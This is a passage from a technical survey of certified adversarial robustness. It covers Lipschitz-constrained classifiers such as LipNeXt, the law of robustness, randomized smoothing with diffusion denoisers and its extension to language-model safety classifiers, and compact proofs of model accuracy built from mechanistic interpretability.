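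The advantage of Wang and Manchester's "sandwich" layers came from a less restrictive constraint. Requiring every layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 often makes the whole network less steep than it could be. In a test on fitting a square wave, a network with orthogonal layers reached only 74% of the steepness its bound allowed. A network with sandwich layers, which constrain neighbouring weight matrices together, reached 99.9%. The product of its spectral norms was 65.9, although its true Lipschitz constant was at most 1.

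Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) explain in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that depth is a particular problem because the slack in each layer's bound multiplies with the slack in all the others. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make very deep networks trainable, also have loose bounds unless designers restrict them.

### LipNeXt

In January 2026, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reported Lipschitz-constrained image classifiers that kept improving up to 2 billion parameters. They changed the architecture and its training in four main ways:

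- The optimizer moves directly between orthogonal matrices. Each step multiplies the current matrix by a matrix exponential, which is expensive to compute. Because steps in large models are small, the first few terms of its series are accurate enough. A correction once per pass through the data removes the accumulated error.
- Shifts replace convolutions. In each block, one sixteenth of the channels moves one position in each of four directions, which mixes information between neighbouring parts of the image. Hu and colleagues prove that, with wrap-around edges, shifts and sign flips are the only single-channel convolutions that preserve all distances.
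- The network takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged, which preserves the length of the signal. A ReLU would discard every negative value.
- The last step before classification combines each channel's values across the image into their Euclidean length, which also keeps the constant at 1.

These operations work in 16-bit arithmetic, which some earlier designs could not use reliably. The billion-parameter network therefore trains at about the same speed as a previous design with 86 million parameters. The table shows the results on the smaller data sets.

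| Data set | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64 million | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 million | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
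| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the larger network did worse at the two larger distances. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small data set. When they added synthetic images from a generative model, increasing the network from 256 to 512 million parameters improved every result on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

For ImageNet, they trained separate networks for two distances, without synthetic images:

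| Distance | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 1 billion | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The clearest evidence on size comes from 400 ImageNet categories at a distance of 1. Hu and colleagues kept the depth at 32 layers and widened the network from 64 million to 1 billion parameters. Each doubling of the parameters added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, which rose from 22.9% to 30.0% with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers at a fixed width helped much less. Certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, and was 26.8% with 128.

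Most of the gain came from higher accuracy. As the network widened, ordinary accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, while the share of correct answers with a certificate rose only from 57% to 58%. Hu and colleagues did not attack the networks, so their results do not show whether the certified radii moved closer to the true ones.

Training data also matters as much as model size in some comparisons. At 36/255 on ImageNet, an earlier network with 86 million parameters certified 40.7% of images after training with synthetic data, nearly as many as the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt. Constraining the weights also still lowers ordinary accuracy. LipNeXt's best on ImageNet is 57%, below the 60% that Zhou and colleagues' compressed MobileNet achieved.

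### The law of robustness

There is a theoretical reason to expect that a good certificate needs a large network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes far more parameters than just fitting it. Let each of m training examples have d input values, and let the labels contain some randomness. If a network with N parameters fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant K satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

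K ≥ √(md/N).

About m parameters can be enough to fit m labels. Keeping K near 1 takes about md, which is d times as many.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a function with a small Lipschitz constant K take nearly the same value on almost all inputs. If labels are randomly +1 or −1, a fixed function of this kind cannot often be close to both values, so for at least one of the labels, it fits an example with a probability of only about exp(−d/K²). Because each label occurs many times, the probability that the function fits all m examples is about exp(−md/K²).

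If training can choose among M functions, the probability that at least one of them fits is at most M × exp(−md/K²). ln M is about N, up to logarithmic factors, as in the parameter-counting bounds. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless N is at least about md/K², and rearranging this gives the law.

Under the law, the lower limit on K falls as 1/√N when the network grows but the data set stays fixed. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the limit stays the same. Bubeck and Sellke also note that the law would not apply if training stopped before the network fit the noise.

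Later papers relaxed some of the law's assumptions. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends it to inputs with more frequent extreme values. Bubeck and Sellke assumed weights of limited size because three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) shows that the law holds for two-layer networks without this limit, up to a logarithmic factor. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves a version for classifiers that counts errors directly.

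### How large is large enough?

The law is hard to convert into a parameter count for real images because pixels are not independent and the data's effective dimension is much lower than the number of pixels. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke assume between 15 and 150 effective dimensions, which gives about 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments with adversarial training, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. The match is rough, and Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

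For ImageNet, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, based on all 14 million images. The standard training set has only 1.28 million, which would lower the estimate to roughly 1 to 10 billion. They also cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is about 40, which would require only about 50 million parameters for the standard training set. LipNeXt's 2 billion parameters could therefore be too few or far more than enough.

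A network large enough to fit the data smoothly may still have poor certificates. The law rules out a smooth fit by a small network, but it doesn't guarantee one by a large network. Even a smooth fit can have poor certificates on new inputs, as an example from Bubeck and Sellke shows. Their function has a small bump at each training input, with a height equal to the label, and is zero everywhere else. It fits every training example with a small Lipschitz constant and takes m(d + 1) parameters, about as few as the law allows. But outside the bumps it gives no information about the label, so its certified accuracy on new inputs would be no better than guessing.

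Training also has to find a smooth function that generalizes, and the certification method has to detect that it is smooth. Mangal and colleagues describe a result showing that such a function exists if inputs with different labels are always at least 2ε apart. It labels all the inputs correctly, and the Lipschitz formula gives the exact distance to the nearest change of label. Training may not find this function, though. Approximating it with a ReLU network also takes more capacity than being robust without a certificate, which is another reason to expect certified networks to be large.

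Some architectures rule out certificates based on a Lipschitz constant, whatever the network's size. Most large language models use attention, in which the input determines the weights that the network applies to it. The output can then change arbitrarily fast as the input grows, so a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built modified versions with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

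## Randomized smoothing and the role of a better base model

Randomized smoothing can certify any classifier, including a transformer with no finite Lipschitz constant. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy with the same base network, and returns the most common label. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot much change the share of copies that get each label, however erratic the base network is.

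### The theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how far the input can move before the majority might change. Their method adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. Let p be the probability that the base network gives the leading label to a noisy copy. If p is above 1/2, the vote returns the same label for every input within a Euclidean distance of

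R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 1 for p = 84.1%, 2 for 97.7% and 3 for 99.87%. With σ = 0.5, a label that wins 97.7% of the vote has a certified radius of 1.

The proof assumes only that the base network gives the leading label to a share p of the noisy copies. Moving the input by a distance r moves the whole cloud of copies by r. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best statistical tests, the leading label's share falls the most when the network divides the input space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. For the label to have a share p of the original cloud, this boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the cloud's centre. After the move, the distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − r, so the label keeps its majority in this worst case, and therefore for every network with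 the same p, as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The flat-boundary network also shows that the theorem is tight. It satisfies the assumption and changes its answer just beyond R, so p and σ alone cannot justify a larger radius.

Brau and colleagues connect this result to Lipschitz certificates. Applying Φ⁻¹ to a label's share of the vote gives a function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ. This bound depends only on the noise, so it is the same for every base network.

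### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Use the binomial distribution to find a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, put it into the formula for R. Otherwise, abstain.

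The second sample has to be new for the same reason that a test set does.

Suppose that all 100,000 copies get the same label. The lower bound is the value of p for which this would happen with probability 0.001, so

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993,

and the radius is about 3.8σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify, even for a network that gives the same label to every possible input. Ten thousand samples can certify at most 3.2σ, and a million at most about 4.35σ.

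This calculation does not use the parameter count N, the width, the depth or the type of layer. The proof is therefore no looser for a network with a billion parameters than for one with a thousand. A larger base network improves the certificate if it answers correctly more often under noise, because this raises p or lets the developer use a larger σ. If a better network still gets 97.7% of the noisy copies right when σ doubles, the certified radius doubles too.

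More noise also makes images harder to recognize. Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet images, since a network trained only on clean images usually fails on noisy ones. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier classified 67% of images correctly and certified 49% at a distance of 0.5. With σ = 1, it certified 12% at a distance of 3, but its accuracy fell to 44%.

### Putting a denoiser first

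A developer can avoid training a special classifier by removing the noise before classification. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) did this with a custom-trained denoiser, but certified only 33% of ImageNet images at a distance of 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. It combined a public diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT, a public classifier with 305 million, without training either further. The theorem still applies because the two models together count as one base classifier.

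The table compares their ImageNet results with the best earlier ones they list. The accuracy column gives the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly without any attack.

| Distance | Noise σ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 77.1% | 38.1% | 39.8% |
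| 2.0 | 1.0 | 60.0% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 60.0% | 13.1% | 23.4% |

At a distance of 1, this is more than twice the 22.4% that the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt certified. However, LipNeXt's certificates hold with certainty, and BEiT was trained on more data.

The advantage disappears at larger distances. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when an image is very noisy, the diffusion model generates details that belong to another category. They use a single denoising step for the same reason. The usual process of many small steps produces sharper images, but the added details are often wrong.

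### Measurements by model size

*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains networks that classify noisy images without a separate denoiser. It reports that certified accuracy on ImageNet rose as the networks grew from 25 to 90 to 177 million parameters, and had not levelled off. The table shows the two larger models, each trained and certified with the same noise.

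| Noise σ | Distance | 90 million parameters | 177 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 76.8% | 77.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 63.0% | 64.0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 67.2% | 68.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 45.6% | 51.2% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 53.2% | 57.2% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 28.0% | 32.6% |

At σ = 0.5, the larger model was only one point more accurate, but the share of images it certified at a distance of 1 was 5.6 points higher. It certified 75% of its correct answers, compared with 68% for the smaller model. In LipNeXt's scaling test, this share hardly changed. The smoothing figures each come from 500 images, so differences of a point or two mean little.

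Lei and colleagues also repeated Carlini's method with a weaker classifier, which had about 90 million parameters. Its accuracy on clean images was 81.4%, compared with BEiT's 88.6%. Certified accuracy was 61.0% at a distance of 0.5 and 41.4% at 1.0, which is 10 and 13 points below the published results. This suggests the choice of classifier matters a lot, although other settings may have differed.

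The base model can also improve without getting larger. In Carlini's CIFAR-10 experiments, replacing a 36-million-parameter network with an 87-million-parameter transformer raised certified accuracy at a distance of 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.0%, but the transformer had also learned from a larger data set. Fine-tuning both networks on denoised images raised their accuracy to 63.8% and 65.5%, and at a distance of 1 the smaller network was then slightly ahead.

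Diffusion denoisers still have the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) compares several methods, and the best is DensePure (2022), with 67.0% at a distance of 1 and 42.2% at a distance of 2. DensePure denoises each noisy copy of an image several times and takes a vote. Lei and colleagues ran it with a weaker classifier and five votes per copy, and got 38.4% and 18.4% at the same distances. Each image took 52 minutes on one GPU, compared with under two minutes for their own 177-million-parameter model.

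More recent work tries to avoid choosing one noise level for all images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that σ can depend on the input as long as it stays constant throughout the certified region. One smoothed network chooses σ and another classifies the image, and the certified radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. On ImageNet, a single system certified 60.6% of images at a distance of 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. Carlini's fixed-noise classifiers do better at each distance, but only if the developer knows the distance in advance.

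### Larger inputs

Increasing the number of input values, d, can weaken a smoothing certificate, although increasing the number of parameters cannot. This happens when the attacker may change every input value by up to ε, as in the box-shaped regions of bound propagation. Changing all d values by ε moves the input a Euclidean distance of ε√d, so a certified radius R covers changes of only up to R/√d per value.

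An ImageNet picture with 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. A radius of 1 therefore covers a change of only about two thirds of a brightness step per value. Covering a change of two steps (2/255) per value takes a radius of about 3, at which Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1% of images.

CIFAR-10 images are smaller, so covering a change of 2/255 requires a radius of only 0.43. The fine-tuned transformer's 65.5% at a radius of 0.5 therefore also holds for changes of 2/255, nearly matching the 66.0% of Kaulen's best network. For 8/255, the required radius is 1.74. The system of Sun and colleagues certified about 9% of images at 1.75, whereas Kaulen's standard-width network certified 35.5% at 8/255. Smoothed classifiers trained for large radii do better than 9%, but the comparison shows how quickly the disadvantage of converting from a radius grows with the size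 of the change.

Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable change per value shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. Normal noise is already within a constant factor of this limit.

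Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger image can tolerate more noise. Enlarging an image from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels replaces each pixel with 16. Averaging those 16 divides the noise by four, so the network can tolerate a σ four times as large. √d is also four times as large, so the certified change per value stays the same. This works when the extra pixels repeat information, but not when the label depends on fine detail that noise would hide.

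For Euclidean distance, the dimension matters less. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on the radius that is proportional to the typical length of the noise divided by √d. For normal noise, that length is about σ√d, so the √d cancels and the limit is about 5σ.

### Cost, confidence and coverage

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with ResNet-50. A base network that needs ten times the computation would make certification take about ten times as long. Prediction without a certificate was faster, at 0.15 seconds per image with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker could cause abstentions by moving an input to where the vote is nearly tied.

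Hu and colleagues object that a method with a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing this chance takes many more samples. Whether a 0.1% chance is acceptable depends on the application, but the second objection is overstated. The number of samples needed grows with ln(1/δ), where δ is the chance of a false certificate, so lowering δ to one in a million only about doubles it. If the number of samples instead stays at 100,000, the largest possible radius falls from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

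The certificate applies to the vote, so a developer who deploys the base network alone gets no guarantee. The vote is also less accurate on clean images. BEiT labels 88.6% of them correctly, compared with 77.1% for its smoothed version at σ = 0.5.

Changing how the votes are counted can invalidate the proof. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) examined the published code for AuditVotes, a smoothing method that discards noisy copies on which the network has low confidence. The code calculates p as a share of the remaining copies, but the theorem requires the share of all copies. If 40,000 of 100,000 copies remain and all receive the same label, the code would report nearly the maximum radius, even though that label won only 40% of all copies, which is too few for any certificate.

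### Language models

Text consists of separate tokens, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that normal noise is not well defined for them. One alternative, which *CluCERT* (2025) describes in earlier work, is to replace random words with a mask. Suppose a text has 100 words and each copy keeps a random 10. If an attacker replaces 5 words, a copy contains none of them with probability

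(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58.

Copies without a replaced word are unchanged, so the attack can change at most 42% of the votes. A label with more than 92% of the vote therefore keeps its majority. With these settings, no majority can be safe against 7 replaced words, because more than half of the copies would contain at least one of them. Keeping fewer words per copy would extend the guarantee to more replacements, but the model would have to classify the text from less of it, and a stronger model could help with that.

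This certificate guarantees that a label, such as "harmful request", stays the same when an attacker replaces a limited number of words. It doesn't cover a long passage added to the prompt. CluCERT first filters the text to keep its core meaning, then computes the radius on the filtered version. Its guarantee therefore applies to changes in the filtered text, and it covers a change to the original prompt only if the filtered result stays within that radius.

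*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models that write answers about images. A separate classifier sorts each answer into a category, such as harmful or harmless, or one of a robot's possible commands. The certificate guarantees that the most common category stays the same when an attacker changes the input by less than the certified radius, though the wording of the answer can still change. The guarantee also depends on how often the classifier is wrong, since a harmful answer that it labels harmless would count as a vote for "harmless".

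The number of model runs is a greater obstacle for language models than for image classifiers. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) smooths a system that uses a language model to detect attacks on computer networks. Its certificates cover small changes to numerical measurements of network traffic, and each uses only 200 samples. Even if all 200 samples agree, the certified radius is only about 1.8σ at 99.9% confidence.

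## Proofs built from an understanding of the network's internals

Mechanistic interpretability uses a trained network's weights and internal activity to try to recover the algorithm the network carries out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used algorithms recovered this way to prove how often a network answers correctly over its whole input distribution. By contrast, randomized smoothing works the same way whatever the base network does inside, and bound propagation uses the weights but not knowledge of the algorithm they carry out.

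Gross and colleagues' proofs have two parts. A program computes a number from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that, for any network with the same architecture, this number is at most the true accuracy. Researchers write the argument once, then run the program on each network to complete the proof for it. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

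A program that always returns zero gives a valid but vacuous lower bound on accuracy. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but this brute-force proof is far too long for most networks. An explanation of the network's internals helps if it leads to a useful bound with far fewer operations than brute force.

No explanation covers everything in a network. Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation, replacing the parts it leaves out with zeros or averages and checking whether the network still works. A compact proof instead assigns those parts whichever values would do the most damage, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. If the network still gives the correct answer, the omitted parts cannot change it. A wrong explanation therefore cannot make the proof false, but it lowers the bound.

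### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained a small transformer to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. It has one attention layer, a width of 32 and about 8,300 parameters. They trained it from 151 random seeds, and the resulting networks averaged 99.92% accuracy on the 16.8 million possible inputs.

The attention layer gives each of the four numbers a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses these weights to average the numbers' contributions to the output. A number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number 1 smaller, so a 20 gets about 40 times the weight of a 17. Each number's contribution mostly favours that number as the answer, so the network attends to the largest number and copies it. The order of the numbers and a direct connection from the last number to the output have little effect.

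The researchers turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of it. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Simplified attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% |
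| Simplified attention scores, crude bound on the rest | 2^22 | 28.4% |
| Simplified direct connection, crude bound on the rest | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The names "cubic" and "sub-cubic" describe how the number of operations grows with the vocabulary, which here is the 64 possible numbers.

### The convexity step

The cubic proof relies on the way attention combines the numbers. Fix the largest number, the last number and one wrong answer. Let aⱼ be the attention score of the number in position j, and let vⱼ be the amount by which that number favours the wrong answer over the right one, with the effect of the direct connection included. The network prefers the right answer exactly when

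Σ e^(aⱼ) vⱼ < 0.

Attention also divides this sum by the total weight, but that does not change its sign. Each number adds its own term, so the sum for the input 5, 9, 20, 12 is the average of the sums for 5, 5, 20, 12 and 9, 9, 20, 12. If both of those sums are negative, the sum for 5, 9, 20, 12 is negative too.

The program therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Position has a small effect on the scores, so the program assumes the worst possible order. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. This and the reuse of intermediate results make the proof about four million times shorter than a brute-force proof. The bound drops, by less than five points, because an input no longer counts toward it if any of the simpler inputs that represent it might fail.

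### Shorter proofs

A sub-cubic proof cannot examine every combination of three numbers, so it has to use more of the explanation of how the network works. Small numbers get little attention, so the program can treat all numbers well below the largest as equally harmful. The required gap below the largest number is typically between 1 and 5. The program counts inputs with closer numbers as errors. These inputs make up about 7% of the total.

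The averaging step tightens the bound on a sum whose terms depend on the same number. Suppose the program needs the minimum of f + g, where both depend on the last number. If f ranges from 0 to 10 and g is always −f, the sum is always zero, but minimizing f and g separately gives −10 because the two minima use different last numbers. If the explanation of the network establishes that f depends on little besides the last number, the program can add the average of f for each last number to g before minimizing, and the result is close to zero. This step raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

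Another step simplifies the attention scores. The scores for every pair of numbers form a 64 × 64 table, which the network computes by multiplying four smaller matrices. According to the explanation, a score depends on the number that receives attention and hardly at all on the last number. A single list of 64 values should then describe almost the whole table. The measurements agree: the table's main component is about 620 times as large as the next one. The program can compute this component exactly and bound the rest without multiplying out the matrices. (Mathematicians call this a low-rank approximation.)

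The ratio between the two components varied among the 151 networks, so Gross and colleagues could test whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. It did when proof length was held fixed. In the simplest version of the method, a ratio higher by 100 was associated with about two more percentage points of guaranteed accuracy, and the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation between networks. But across all 102 strategies, those that used more of the explanation had looser bounds, because their proofs were also shorter.

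The short proof in the last row of the table fails badly, with a guarantee that covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. The direct connection has little real effect, but the proof uses a crude bound on what the simplification leaves out, and that bound is too large to guarantee the answer for the other inputs.

A held-out test would certify the average accuracy more tightly than any of these short proofs. With 10,000 random inputs and about eight errors, the binomial bound would guarantee at least 99.8% accuracy at 99% confidence. The compact proof has no chance of error from sampling, though, and it identifies groups of inputs on which the network is always right. It can therefore also give a bound if some inputs become more common than they were in training. (Like most verifiers, it treats the network's arithmetic as exact.)

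### Longer inputs and a larger vocabulary

Gross and colleagues applied the same strategies to networks that find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. The cubic proof guaranteed accuracies of at least 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, respectively, and each proof took less than two minutes. Brute force for 20 numbers would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The advantage of a compact proof over brute force therefore grows with the number of possible inputs.

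But the networks themselves hardly grew in these tests. The closest thing to a test of model size was doubling the vocabulary to 128 for networks that read 10 numbers, which raised the parameter count by about half. True accuracy barely changed, but the bounds loosened, with the cubic bound falling from 91.4% to 88.2% and the best sub-cubic bound from 67.4% to 62.2%. One comparison between very small networks cannot establish a trend.

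### Errors that compound

The bounds loosen mainly because of small leftovers in the weights. When the researchers removed the main structure from each of the four matrices behind the attention scores, the remaining entries looked like random noise. In one network, the product of these leftovers changed the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7, so the leftovers do little harm.

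To save operations, however, a short proof must bound this product without calculating it in full. The table compares the results of several methods for the same network.

| Method | Bound on the change |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and measure | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them and track differences within rows | 5.67 |
| Multiply the largest stretch factors of the four matrices | 43 |
| Track differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 |
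| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

The random entries mostly cancel in the full product, but a method that handles each matrix separately loses this cancellation, as interval propagation does.

Tracking one matrix at a time requires computation that grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. But using this method for the attention scores lowered the average guaranteed accuracy from 67.5% to 31.6%. For the network in the table, it overstates the error by a factor of 52 over four matrices, or about 2.7 per matrix. If the same factor per matrix applied to a chain of 12 matrices, the method would overstate the error by a factor of about 140,000.

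Gross and colleagues call these leftovers "compounding structureless errors". They suspect that for many networks, no short explanation exists of why the errors don't add up. If so, better interpretability tools would not solve the problem, because a proof would need either a long calculation or a pessimistic assumption. They suggest replacing worst-case errors with typical-case ones, which would give up the guarantee.

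### A layer that computes an integral

The network that finds the largest number has no multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block of ReLU neurons that follows attention in most transformers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer with an MLP. Given two numbers a and b, it computes the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into and comes out of its 512 neurons, but not how the neurons produce the result.

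Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds mainly to a single frequency, k. The input makes the neuron respond as a wave with a certain phase φ, and the neuron's effect on the outputs is a wave with a phase of almost exactly 2φ. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full circle and c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron acts as one rectangle under the curve, as in the method for estimating areas that students learn in calculus.

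With this explanation, a program can bound the layer's error without trying every input. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so at a distance x from the neuron's phase, the rectangle's height is wrong by at most 2x. Adding these errors over all the rectangles gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. The program also adds the error from neurons whose output phase is not exactly double the input phase. Its running time depends on the number of neurons and possible answers, not on the 3,481 pairs of inputs.

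For the network studied most closely, the proved bound on the error was between 48% and 70% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency, while the true error was between 3% and 5%. The bound is nonvacuous because it is below 100%, but it is 11 to 16 times the true error. It covers only how closely the layer matches the formula, not how often the whole network is right.

The explanation did not fit every network. Of the 151 networks trained from different seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies for all neurons. In those 100, the layer closely approximated the integral in 82% of the cases examined. The median bound in these cases was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive method.

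This is the most promising of these examples for larger networks. If m neurons share a frequency and their phases are evenly spaced, the rectangle error is at most 2π²/m, so doubling the number of neurons halves this bound. The explanation doesn't get longer, because the same rule describes every neuron. But extra neurons would not reduce the error from inexact phases unless each neuron also followed the rule more closely. Yip and colleagues trained all of their networks with 512 neurons, so they did not test either effect.

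### Choosing between explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of how such networks work. Their networks take two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and compute the result of applying one after the other. Two earlier papers had proposed different algorithms for such networks. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed and proposed a third algorithm.

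Their program uses the explanation to build an idealized network and bounds how far the real network's outputs can be from the ideal ones. It counts an input as correct if the idealized network's margin for the right answer is larger than this bound. The idealized network is symmetrical, with the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so checking one pair is enough. In theory, this makes the proof shorter than brute force by a factor proportional to the number of rearrangements. In practice, the proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 for brute force.

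Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and close to zero for most of the others. The average guarantee across all 100 was 50.4%. They found that many of the networks with low guarantees did not actually fit the explanation, for instance because they lacked some of the necessary combinations of neurons. Without those networks, the average was 91.7%. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed 0% for every network.

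Researchers usually test an explanation by changing part of the network and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Wu and colleagues tried this on a network that the earlier explanation could not describe, and the results still supported that explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes compact proofs as a promising test because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous bound may only mean that the researchers did a poor job of turning a good explanation into a proof.

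### Building proofs from crosscoders

Researchers wrote all of these proofs by hand, for one task and one architecture at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026) proposes a general recipe based on crosscoders. A crosscoder is a network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Once researchers have a procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof, they can apply it to any model that has a crosscoder.

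For each input in a data set, the crosscoder provides the strength of every feature, and from these it approximates the activity in each layer. Let εₗ be a bound on the distance between this approximation and the true activity in layer l. If the layer's Lipschitz constant is Kₗ, then the bound can be carried forward with

εₗ = Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + τₗ.

The first term is the error from earlier layers, which layer l can multiply by up to Kₗ. The second, τₗ, is the new error that appears when the layer starts from the crosscoder's approximation of its input. After the last layer, the program adds the distance between the crosscoder's approximation of the output and the correct answer. The total bounds the model's loss on that input.

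As in the norm bounds, this bound grows quickly with depth because it contains a product over layers. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so the bound would also need a constant that holds over a limited range of inputs.

Each layer adds error partly because features interact. The program can calculate each feature's individual effect in advance, but a ReLU's response to several features is not the sum of its responses to each. For MLP layers, the paper's method keeps only the feature that contributes most to each neuron and assumes the worst case for the rest.

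The resulting bound is nonvacuous for a single MLP layer but not for a whole model. The method for attention layers is incomplete, and the paper has no worked-out method for layer normalization, which rescales the activity between layers. Few pairs of features seem to matter in attention, which is encouraging. In one example, a single pair had a much stronger effect on the attention scores than any other.

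The researchers also trained crosscoders with a penalty on interactions, using a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Without the penalty, the largest feature supplied an average of 30% of a neuron's total input from features. The penalty raised this to 60% with almost no increase in the crosscoder's reconstruction error, and to 92% with a 25% increase. But the crosscoders described the later layers poorly. Replacing a layer's activity with the crosscoder's version preserved over 90% of that layer's effect on the loss in the first layer, but only 13% in the last.

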